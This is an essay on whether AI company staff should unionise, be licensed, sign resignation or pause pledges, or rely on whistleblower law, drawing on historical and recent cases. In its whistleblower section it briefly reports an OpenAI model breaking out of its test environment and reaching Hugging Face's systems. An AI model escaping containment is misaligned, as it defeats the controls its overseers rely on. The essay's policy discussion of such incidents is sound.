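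Finally, doctors can lose their licences and patients can sue them, whereas AI developers face few comparable penalties. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that simply having a code of conduct has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

This evidence counts against proposals that consist only of a promise. Suskind (2025), in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, suggests a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Engineers would swear, among other things, not to create tools "that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed". Read literally, this demanding promise would rule out publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because nobody can recall them once other people have copies. But Suskind, a surgeon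 writing in TIME, proposes no body to decide whether an engineer has broken the oath. The oath would give the engineer with the failed test another reason to refuse, but no extra protection.

A licence is a way to enforce a code, so the evidence does not count against it. Mittelstadt himself recommends licensing developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police. A licensing law would supply much of the accountability he finds missing. The lack of a common aim is also less serious than it looks, because AI engineers could accept a duty to third parties without agreeing about everything else. A structural engineer has no patient either and often works for a client who wants to save money, but still has to design a building that won't fall on passers-by. A licence would do less about the history and methods that AI engineering lacks, which take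 time to develop.

Choi (2024) argues in *AI Malpractice* that a malpractice standard compares engineers with the customs of their field, but there is little agreement about what AI developers owe the public. Tests of AI models are also immature. Models often do worse in the real world than in testing, and can behave strangely when someone attacks them. For now, he would apply strict liability, under which whoever is responsible for the AI pays for the harm even if they took every precaution.

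Sharma replies that the lack of agreed standards is a reason to create the profession, because licensing would force engineers to write them down. Choi's own account gives this some support, since he notes that courts began applying malpractice rules to doctors and lawyers when both occupations had little prestige and plenty of infighting. He also expects AI work to be easier to standardise than ordinary software work, partly because developers can measure a model's errors on a set of test cases.

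But Choi does not think agreement among AI experts leads to malpractice law. In his view, courts should defer to a profession when its experts must use judgement and can't settle on one right way to work. If AI experts do agree on baseline standards, an ordinary jury can apply them. He also regards a licence as neither necessary nor sufficient for a malpractice standard, whereas Sharma cites courts that refused to recognise computer malpractice partly because the field had no licensing. If Choi is right, legislators could license AI engineers and judges could still deny them the protection of a malpractice standard.

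Tying the law to custom carries a further danger. If every leading company releases models with known faults and promises to fix them later, that becomes the custom, and the jury in a malpractice case may not ask whether it is reasonable. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of Choi's article notes that developers might face much greater liability under the ordinary standard. A malpractice rule introduced too early could therefore protect engineers at the expense of the people their models harm.

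Sharma's reply is convincing for standards of procedure. Engineers don't have to agree on how dangerous a model is to agree that nobody may delete a failed result, or that someone outside the product team must repeat the test. A board could write rules like these in months. The reply is much less convincing on how safe a model must be before release. Medicine often learned where to set such thresholds from disasters, and a profession that hopes to prevent a catastrophe can't wait to learn from one. Some company picked the 99% in the example above, and a licensing board would at first have little better basis for choosing a number.

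### Work that needs no licence

Even good standards would not cover everyone. Sharma exempts research laboratories and open-source communities because, she argues, they are not building systems for the public, just as a doctor studying a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. But medical researchers who experiment on people still need approval from an ethics committee. The exemption would also weaken a ban she imagines the profession imposing on the open release of highly capable models. Meta could not order its engineers to publish such a model, but an unlicensed volunteer outside the company could still do so.

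A model that a company keeps for itself could also avoid the licensing requirement. If the licence covers only commercial products, the company in the example could cancel the launch and use the same model for its own research without a licensed engineer's approval. This gap is serious because staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are worried about models their employers have not released. The Irish proposal could cover such models more easily, since it requires a signature for development and deployment, but the law would have to say that use inside the company counts as deployment. Legislators could also require a signature for any model above a certain capability, whether or not it is for sale, before training finishes and again before anyone uses it.

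AI-written code raises a different problem because an AI cannot hold or lose a licence. Making one engineer answer for the whole product, as happened after the Kansas City collapse, would at least settle who is responsible, but that engineer may have no realistic way to check the work. If AI systems produce 10,000 lines of code in a day and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, reviewing one day's output takes more than four working days. Engineers would have to rely on automated checks, and by signing they would be vouching for those checks more than for the code. The standards would then have to specify which checks are good enough, including when an engineer may trust one AI system to inspect another's work.

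## The case for staff associations, public letters and resignation pledges

Supporters of staff associations think AI staff can do most of what matters without winning union recognition or persuading a legislature to license their profession. Staff can tell the public what they know, lobby for laws, and promise in advance to stop work together. Managers can join in too, whereas a union's bargaining unit might exclude them.

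The best evidence for this view comes from scientists who organised over earlier technologies that frightened them.

### The atomic scientists and their successors

In June 1945 seven scientists working on the atomic bomb in Chicago warned the American government that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. Their report, named after the physicist James Franck, who chaired the group, proposed first demonstrating the bomb to the world over a desert or a barren island. The same month, four senior physicists who advised the government concluded that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

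One of the seven, Leo Szilard, then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed the final version in July. Because the work was secret, they sent it through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August. The petition almost certainly never reached Truman, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

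The signatories knew more about the bomb than almost anyone, but they could not go to the press and had not threatened to stop work. By July the bomb was ready anyway. Resigning achieved little more. Joseph Rotblat, the only scientist known to have quit the project for reasons of conscience, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, and the work went on without him.

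Scientists had far more influence after the war, when they could speak openly. In the autumn of 1945, groups from several bomb laboratories formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. They opposed a War Department-backed bill that would have let serving officers run the new atomic energy agency and imposed long prison terms on scientists who breached secrecy. Members travelled to Washington to explain nuclear physics to congressmen and reporters. The bill stalled, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a commission of five civilians.

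The scientists had help, since Truman no longer favored the bill and Senator Brien McMahon was championing an alternative. The new law kept strict secrecy, and the civilian commission went on to build the hydrogen bomb. The federation helped change who controlled the technology, but it did not prevent the arms race that the Franck report had predicted.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group rather than a trade union, began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969. It grew out of a protest in which some staff and students stopped research for a day to discuss the military uses of their work. The university continued its military research. The group had more success with the narrow technical question of whether a nuclear reactor's emergency cooling system would work if a main pipe broke. It challenged the government's calculations at hearings that began in 1972, where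 engineers from government laboratories admitted to similar doubts. At the end of 1973 the regulator tightened its rules, for example by cutting the maximum temperature for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The change was modest, but the campaign shows how an outside group can use what insiders know.

Biologists went further and stopped some of their own work. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. No one is known to have broken the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that matched the risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health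 turned this agreement into guidelines that the laboratories it funded had to follow.

Asilomar is the most encouraging precedent for AI staff, because the researchers acted before an accident. But they were pausing a few kinds of experiment in a young field that depended heavily on public grants, and most of them could work on something else in the meantime. AI staff would be stopping work on their employer's main product. The same difference weakens a newer comparison in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 LessWrong post inspired by synthetic biologists who agreed to halt work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Those biologists had pioneered the research themselves and were much freer to drop it than AI staff would be.

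### A promise to leave together

Under another LessWrong proposal from 2026, AI staff would publicly agree to resign if their company crossed certain red lines. Everyone would sign the same text, since an employer could more easily ignore hundreds of slightly different promises. A third party would collect the signatures in confidence and publish the number, so the company would know how many people it could lose but not which ones. The third party might also decide whether the company had crossed a line.

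*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a less demanding pledge than resignation. Staff would stop working on more capable models for a fixed number of months once enough of their peers had made the same pledge. They could take leave or keep working, but only on safety. The scheme would ideally cover seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and a website would show the number of pledges at each company under a code name. One advantage over resigning is that the most worried staff could return to work afterwards, provided the company hadn't dismissed them.

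Both proposals are meant to solve a problem that can keep even willing people from acting. Suppose ten researchers would all stop work in the right circumstances. The first will stop whatever anyone else does, the second once one colleague has stopped, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten stop. Now suppose the second researcher left last month for a university job. Only the first of the remaining nine stops, because each of the others is waiting for at least two people, even though opinion among the staff is almost the same as before. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in 1978, using rioters as his example.

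A conditional pledge binds nobody until enough people have signed, so someone who would have waited for two colleagues and someone who would have waited for fifty can sign on the same day. But one missing signature can still keep the pledge from taking effect. If 100 researchers work on a model and the pledge requires 60 signatures, nobody has to resign when only 59 sign, even though one more signature could have led the company to lose more than half the team.

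Even 60 signatures may be too few if some people break their word. Suppose the walkout fails unless at least 60 people leave, and each signatory has a 95% chance of keeping the promise. With 60 signatures, the chance that enough people leave is less than 5%. With 65 it is almost 90%, and with 70 it is close to 100%. This assumes that people decide independently. In practice many might waver at once, for example after management offers everyone a raise, so the organisers would want a larger margin.

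Publishing the count shows staff how close they are to the threshold, but if the count is low, management can also see that it has little to fear. According to the post proposing a temporary halt, even a failed pledge would have some value, because a low number of signatures would be evidence against letting the industry regulate itself. That might help campaigners for regulation, but not the few who had signed. A safer design would keep the number secret until it passed some minimum. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, similarly contacts a lawyer only once several people have named the same person.

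Confidential signing is also difficult because someone has to check that each signatory works at the company. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address.

According to the resignation proposal, the hardest part is choosing the red lines. Employees could promise to leave "if the company stops taking safety seriously", but this is too vague because management will always say that it does. A promise to leave if a model helps someone kill a thousand people is clear, but the resignations would come too late to prevent the harm. The company could also evade a red line against releasing a model that has failed a safety test by calling the launch a "limited preview" or switching to an easier test. A third party could rule on whether the company had crossed the line, but it would have to settle the same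 arguments, perhaps without seeing the company's documents.

Red lines about procedure would be easier to judge. An outsider can tell, for instance, whether a company has released a model before publishing the test results it promised. But few people would resign and give up their unvested shares because a report came out a week late. Such red lines would work better with the temporary halt than with resignation, because staff would risk less.

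Foreign staff have more to lose than their colleagues. In the United States, people on H-1B work visas who lose their jobs have 60 days to find a new sponsor. About two-thirds of the country's top AI researchers were educated abroad, though some of them have since become citizens or permanent residents. Under the resignation proposal, non-profits could hire those who need a visa, since non-profits are exempt from the annual cap on H-1B visas. But the non-profits would have to provide real jobs, possibly for dozens of people at once.

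### What staff need before they can speak out

A red line also does little good if the people who see the company cross it can't tell anyone. In the 2024 letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", AI staff complained about gaps in whistleblower law. Its 13 signatories included current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (The Spokesman-Review). They called on companies to lift non-disclosure agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously (Stars and Stripes, 2024). They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

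One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had recently left OpenAI and put almost $2 million of vested shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage, while the law offered him little protection. OpenAI then released most former employees from similar promises. As with DeepMind's lifelong ban, publicity worked without a recognised union or a licence.

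British law already limits such a ban, because a contract cannot stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure". This includes a report, made in the public interest, that someone's health or safety is likely to be in danger. A DeepMind engineer in London could therefore warn management about a dangerous model despite the ban. Telling a newspaper would be riskier, because the law protects wider disclosures only under stricter conditions.

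Other whistleblower laws differ in what people can report and who gets protection.

| Law | What staff can report | Who gets protection | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A danger from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), or a breach of the law itself | Staff whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks | In force since January 2026 |
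| EU AI Act, through the EU's whistleblower directive | A breach of the Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | In force for breaches of the Act since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of the law | Employees, plus contractors in the defence-bill version | Proposed |

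The threshold in California's SB 53 leaves out many worrying events. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. The law also covers a fairly narrow group of staff, so an engineer who discovered the danger while working on something else might not be protected.

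The federal bill would cover that engineer and set a lower threshold. Six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. Staff who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court, where they could win back their job and twice their lost pay. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that they could not sign these rights away. In June 2026 two of the sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by early December.

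Retaliation is hard to prove even under good laws. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like this, which discourages everyone still at the company from raising concerns. The EU directive helps because once someone shows that they made a report and were then treated worse, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

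These laws give much less protection to people who go straight to the public, which an association would often ask its members to do. SB 53 mainly protects reports to managers and officials. The EU directive protects public disclosures only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger.

Staff who sign public letters get their protection more from their numbers and from stating only opinions that reveal no secrets. The 1,171 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) were fairly safe on both counts, and addressed their request to the American government. Staff groups and unions have also lobbied Congress together. One joint statement, published by Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, calls for a ban on using AI for mass surveillance and autonomous killing.

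### Quitting or staying

An association also has to decide what to tell members who think their company has already gone too far. This question became urgent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic attracted enormous attention. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, had already resigned publicly that February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

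In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) attributes the difference largely to timing. People had issued similar warnings for years without being noticed outside their own circles, but by September events such as the Hugging Face break-in had made the public more willing to listen. If Lambert is right, the next researcher to resign can't count on the same reaction.

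Two employees who stayed at Anthropic publicly confirmed some of Coxon's claims, Fortune reported. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). One participant in the LessWrong discussion *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* counts this support as part of the value of Coxon's departure. An association could plan for such support by having members inside the company ready to confirm what a departing colleague says.

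Scott Alexander, who wants AI staff to unionise, thinks a general call to quit would do harm. In November he coined "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that companies and employees worried about alignment should stop work whatever their rivals do. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he thinks much of the remaining hope rests on leading companies that take alignment seriously, and that telling them and their staff to stop would ruin that hope.

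Mowshowitz accepts that the world needs to prepare for the possibility that AI development is never paused. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thinks moderate forms of quitting and raising the alarm would probably help even without a pause.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that racing ahead to have more time for safety later amounts in practice to racing simply to beat a rival country. Scott Alexander replied that if governments won't agree to a pause, his second choice is for the most safety-minded companies to arrange one among themselves (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*).

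*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes an option besides racing and shutting down. A company could stop its capability research for a while, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody else pauses. Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, doubts that it is any easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do. A staff pledge with a published count avoids part of this problem, because everyone can see whether it has reached 60 signatures.

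Staying and arguing for change can be frustrating too. The participant in the LessWrong discussion guesses that a company would rarely fire someone for refusing capabilities work and would more likely sideline them. A former DeepMind employee writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that they spent months asking people, including respected senior figures, to help keep the company's commitment against autonomous weapons. Nearly all declined. Some may have disagreed or had other reasons, but anyone who held back for fear of standing alone might have signed a pledge that took effect only once fifty others had signed.

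## The case against relying on AI staff for safety

Unions, licences and pledges would all give AI staff more power over what their employers build. Sceptics object that staff have no right to that power, that they would use it badly, or that it would get in the way of better safeguards. The sources of these arguments include the American government's quarrel with Anthropic, the Effective Altruism Forum and a 1962 book by the economist Milton Friedman.

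### Nobody elected AI staff

In October 2026 a source close to the Trump administration complained to Axios reporter Maria Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy, although a White House official praised the company as a partner. Curi found that other policymakers resented companies for switching between opposing and supporting regulation. She writes that any deal the companies strike with the government will also have to satisfy their top scientists. Voters did not choose these highly paid scientists and cannot remove them.

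The government set out the argument more fully when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company in a post on X of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide such things, "not unelected tech executives" (reproduced in techyes' *Pentagon designates anthropic supply chain risk ai standoff*, 2026). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*).

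Hegseth's argument about executives applies at least as well to their staff, because a union or an association answers only to its members, while an executive answers to a board. Friedman warned in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that if businessmen act as civil servants instead of as employees of their shareholders, the public will sooner or later insist on electing or appointing them. Engineers who withhold their work to change defence policy invite the same response.

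People who dislike the administration can share the worry. Vitalik Buterin thinks the AI scene around San Francisco has shifted from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. He was criticising people who want a few responsible companies to race ahead on everyone's behalf, but staff who stopped that race would also be a small coalition acting for everyone.

Anthropic argued that a supplier who refuses a job has not taken over the customer's decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the government had punished Anthropic unlawfully, but also that the department was free to choose its vendors. Hegseth had told the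 company that he had many other vendors to choose from.

That defence works for one company, or for a union at one company, but much less well for the strikes across several companies that some union supporters want. If staff at every leading company refused the same job, the Pentagon would have no leading company left to turn to, and "veto" would be a fair word for the refusal. The objection therefore becomes more serious as AI staff become better organised.

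This objection has little force against staff who only report what they know. An engineer who tells a regulator that the company skipped a required test leaves the regulator to decide what to do about it. Amodei defended Anthropic's limits partly on similar grounds. He told the Pentagon in an email that the limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. AI staff can reasonably claim to know when a model is too unreliable to control a weapon, but they have no special knowledge of which wars are just.

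Staff can also argue about policy without deciding it. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the case that ended with the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), but the judges ruled against the company. Elected officials don't always agree on what the public wants, either. For example, a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) called the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic a "chilling abuse of government power".

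Organised staff take power away from voters when they block something lawful that an elected government has asked for, especially if no other supplier can provide it, but not when they ask a company to disclose a danger or keep a rule it has published. Evidence can't settle who ought to decide, but a list of what organised staff have demanded would show how often this problem arises.

### Do AI staff want more safety than their bosses?

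Hegseth worries that people at AI companies will refuse too much, while several participants in the Effective Altruism Forum discussions worry that they will refuse too little. Both could be right, because someone who won't work on weapons may be happy to release a risky chatbot.

One participant in *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* had talked to employees of major AI companies and thought they were generally less concerned about safety than their managers. The participant admits that this is limited evidence, but if it is typical, giving staff more power could backfire. Another participant compares a union of AI staff to those of fossil-fuel workers, police officers and dockworkers, whose interests often differ from the public's, and argues that it would still want the employer to commercialise AI aggressively.

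AI staff also chose this work, and people who think that nobody should build advanced AI mostly don't apply. The worried people who do apply may gather at whichever company takes safety most seriously. A participant in *Unions for AI safety?* points out that this leaves fewer of them everywhere else. Unions would then be most cautious at the companies that were already the most careful and had the least need for them.

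Owning shares in their employer gives engineers a conflict of interest over safety. Suppose an engineer holds $4 million of shares, and delaying a model by six months would cut their value by 10%, or $400,000. American agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, a purely selfish engineer should support the delay only if it cuts their own chance of being killed by at least about three percentage points. A delay that cut everyone's risk by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth less than $400,000 to the engineer, yet it would save an expected 340,000 lives in the United States alone.

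Managers have the same conflict of interest, and usually own more shares. A participant in *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* argues that managers gain from talking about safety but not from acting on it, because the first company to deploy a powerful model takes much of the profit while everyone bears the risk. Workers without stock options would gain less from moving fast and might lose their jobs as a result. This argument is good for the participant's own example, contractors who moderate content, but much weaker for researchers with millions of dollars in shares.

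The public statements are hard to interpret. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. Managers might be as cautious as their staff, or they might be making statements that commit them to nothing, as the forum participant predicts. Surveys of beliefs have a similar weakness. Fortune cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from AI at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. The survey covered the whole field, not just staff at the leading companies, and it didn't measure what respondents would give up to lower the risk.

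A better survey would ask staff and managers anonymously whether they would delay a launch by three months if it cost them a tenth of their shares, and compare their answers at each company. A union's votes on real demands would be better evidence still, since members would be risking real money.

How much motive matters also depends on what staff are relied on to do. If 2% of a company's 500 researchers are seriously worried about safety, ten people might report a skipped test, which could be plenty, but ten people can't win a strike ballot. Doubts about motive are therefore a stronger argument against relying on staff to stop a dangerous project than against protecting the few who would report one.

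### Safety as a reason to keep people out

Friedman thought that occupations seek licences mainly to protect themselves from competition. Barbers care a great deal about the rules for barbers, while their customers spend too little on haircuts to bother lobbying. So barbers ask the legislature to license their trade, and they end up running the licensing system. Friedman cites the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn's finding that 75% of American licensing boards consisted entirely of licensed practitioners. These boards can make entry harder, which reduces competition and lets existing practitioners charge more.

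His main example is medicine, where he thought the case for a licence was strongest. He called the American Medical Association perhaps the strongest trade union in the country, because its council decided which medical schools counted towards a licence. During the Depression, the council told schools that they were admitting more students than they could train properly, and within a year or two every school had cut its intake. Many doctors fled Germany and Austria after Hitler came to power in 1933, yet the United States admitted no more foreign-trained doctors in the next five years than in the previous five.

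Friedman thought that doctors sincerely wanted high standards and were not plotting to raise their pay. Their sincerity let them accept restrictions they would otherwise have rejected. This makes his argument harder for AI staff to dismiss, since they too could be sincere about safety and still end up with a closed shop.

Steven Landsburg retells Friedman's chapter in the Fraser Institute's *Policy Analysis* (2022), adding the newer example of New York State, where would-be barbers have to sign up for 53 days of training. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensing in the United States is associated with about 18% higher wages, roughly the same as the effect of a union. Higher wages alone don't prove that safety is a pretext, because customers might be paying for better work.

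Restricting entry could even make AI less safe. Suppose the law requires a licensed engineer to approve each of 2,000 releases a year. With 1,000 licensed engineers, each has six months per release. If the profession doubles its training requirements and the number falls to 500, the engineers are better trained but have only three months per release. Friedman recounts a lawyers' meeting at which a speaker mocked strict entry standards by comparing them to a ban on any car worse than a Cadillac, and an audience member took the comparison seriously and agreed that the country should accept only "Cadillac lawyers".

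Governments can also use licensing to exclude people for their politics. In 1952 Texas made applicants for a pharmacist's licence swear that they were not communists. President Trump has called Anthropic's people "Leftwing nut jobs", and a president with influence over an AI licensing board might also keep his critics out of the industry. The engineers most willing to resist the government would then be most likely to lose their licences.

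Friedman himself supplies the best reply to his case against licensing. He saw no ground for the state to intervene when an incompetent doctor harms only a patient who agreed to the treatment. But he accepted that the risk of a doctor's bad treatment starting an epidemic, and so harming other people, could justify a licence if the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon is very close to his example. He preferred certificates that customers may ignore, but these would not protect other people from the epidemic.

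This exception covers only work that could seriously harm outsiders. It would support a licence for the engineer who approves a frontier model, but not for one who builds a film recommendation tool. Chinmayi Sharma's licence for people who build commercial AI products is much broader than this exception, while the Irish proposal for a single responsible signature is closer to fitting it. People who want AI to develop more slowly might welcome a shortage of engineers, but companies could have AI do more of the work instead, and the shortage would also affect safety research.

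People could judge a professional body's motives by its entry rules. Friedman's suspicions would look justified if the body required citizenship, as the American Medical Association recommended for doctors, or made its exam harder whenever jobs were scarce, but not if it trained more people when the number of models grew. Later research on whether licensed engineers do safer work can help show whether the benefits of any restriction outweigh its harms.

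### A distraction from the law

Only a law can bind every company in a country, which suggests that people worried about AI should spend their time on legislation and public inspectors. Legislation can also be faster than organizing staff. California's legislature took up and passed its AI safety law, SB 53, in less than nine months in 2025, while DeepMind's union drive has gone nearly two years without a ballot.

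The worse danger is that a staff body could make laws less likely. Ben Wagner, who studies technology policy, argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that companies were using ethical commitments as a softer alternative to legal rules. A company with an ethics board and a union agreement could tell legislators that its own experts already check its models. The union might even help the company lobby, as the United Auto Workers did in 2002 when it joined American carmakers in opposing stricter fuel-economy standards. Even a union of AI staff that was more cautious than management could do harm if it opposed laws stricter than its members wanted.

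This objection largely doesn't apply to a licence, because a licence is itself a legal requirement. Supporters of unions and associations can reply that inspectors need staff to tell them which results are missing from the company's records. A 2024 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips exposed 43% of the workplace fraud cases it examined, and about half of those tips came from employees. Fraud differs from a dangerous model, but both are easier to hide from inspectors than from colleagues.

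Government inspection also has problems. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of the American government's new process for advanced AI were still confidential in August 2026. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the federal centre for AI safety, an independent division of the Commerce Department, have also been reporting informally to a White House office. An inspectorate that answers to the president may be lenient with a model the president wants. AI staff who can speak publicly offer some protection against this, but only if they know what the inspectors overlooked.

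Organised staff might also help pass laws. OpenAI employees told Curi they had helped push the company towards working with state legislators. It has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI says its policy positions reflect what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources also say executives were responding to a wider political backlash, so the staff may deserve only some of the credit.

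Lobbying records could help show which effect is stronger. If companies start citing staff agreements as a reason not to pass new laws, and legislators accept the excuse, the diversion argument will look right. If inspectors find that many of their best cases began with a call from an employee, excluding staff would make the law harder to enforce.

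## What AI staff have demanded together and what they won

Technology workers have made joint demands about AI since at least 2018, mostly without a union. Their campaigns offer some evidence on whether organised AI staff would press for safety and whether their employers would listen.

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield studied the early campaigns, looking at AI researchers both as experts whom governments consult and as workers whom employers need. He thought they had won some notable successes because they shared a culture and their skills were scarce, but he was unsure how long either condition would last.

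Collective Action in Tech, an online archive of protests by technology workers, covers a wider range of cases. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, by Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, draws on the archive to sort the reasons workers give for wanting a say over AI. Some say the system will be used on them, some say they built it, and some say they know better than anyone how it behaves. Because the archive records only public protests, it misses private successes, such as when a manager quietly drops a project after three engineers complain.

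### Google from Project Maven to the 2024 dismissals

In 2018 Google staff learned that their company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. IPS Journal recounts that they circulated an open letter, asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to plan protests. The letter asked Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About 4,000 people, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed it, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would let the contract lapse in March 2019, and published the principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

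A year later the contract had ended and the principles were in force. The staff had still won less than they asked for, because the principles allowed other military work, and in 2025 Google dropped its commitment on weapons. Palantir took over the Pentagon work, Lovely notes, and Maven later became the Pentagon's way of using Anthropic's AI in classified settings.

Google gave up little money. According to leaked emails, the contract was worth about $15 million, and Google hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was less than 0.2% of its parent company's 2018 revenue.

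Far more people took part when the issue was their own treatment. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google staff, over a fifth of the workforce, walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. That was five times as many as had signed the letter, even though walking out is riskier. Within a week Google stopped forcing employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration.

Pressure from Google staff also led the company to end an AI oversight body. In spring 2019, more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member of Google's new outside council on AI ethics. She was the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and they objected to her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the whole council just over a week after announcing it. The council could only give advice, so its end probably did little harm to safety, but the petitioners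 could not make Google appoint a better one.

Other companies didn't follow Google's example on military work. In February 2019, Microsoft employees asked the company to stop supplying the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from elected governments. Two years later, the Army agreed to buy headsets from Microsoft in a deal worth up to $22 billion.

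By 2024 Google had become much less tolerant of staff protests too. That April, staff held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud-computing contract that Google and Amazon had signed with the Israeli government. Google dismissed about 50 people, roughly one employee in 3,600, and still had the contract a year later. It said all those dismissed had taken part in disrupting the workplace, while the organisers said some had only been bystanders. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told staff that the office was not a place to "debate politics".

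The sit-ins were more disruptive than the Maven letter and had far fewer supporters, so we can't conclude from the two cases that only Google's attitude changed. But anyone at Google who considered protesting after April 2024 knew they could be fired for it.

### The letter that brought Sam Altman back

In the most successful campaign by AI staff so far, nearly everyone at OpenAI campaigned against the board that was supposed to restrain the company. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors. On 17 November 2023, the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them.

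Within days of the board's vote to remove Sam Altman, more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and follow him, according to AIPressRoom's *OpenAI Ponders How to Crush Staff Revolt*. They demanded that he return and that the directors resign. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. One of the three, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had changed sides and signed the letter. The New York Times credited strong staff support for Altman's return, according to Zafar's *OpenAI’s Employees Saved Sam Altman & Secured His Return Says Report*.

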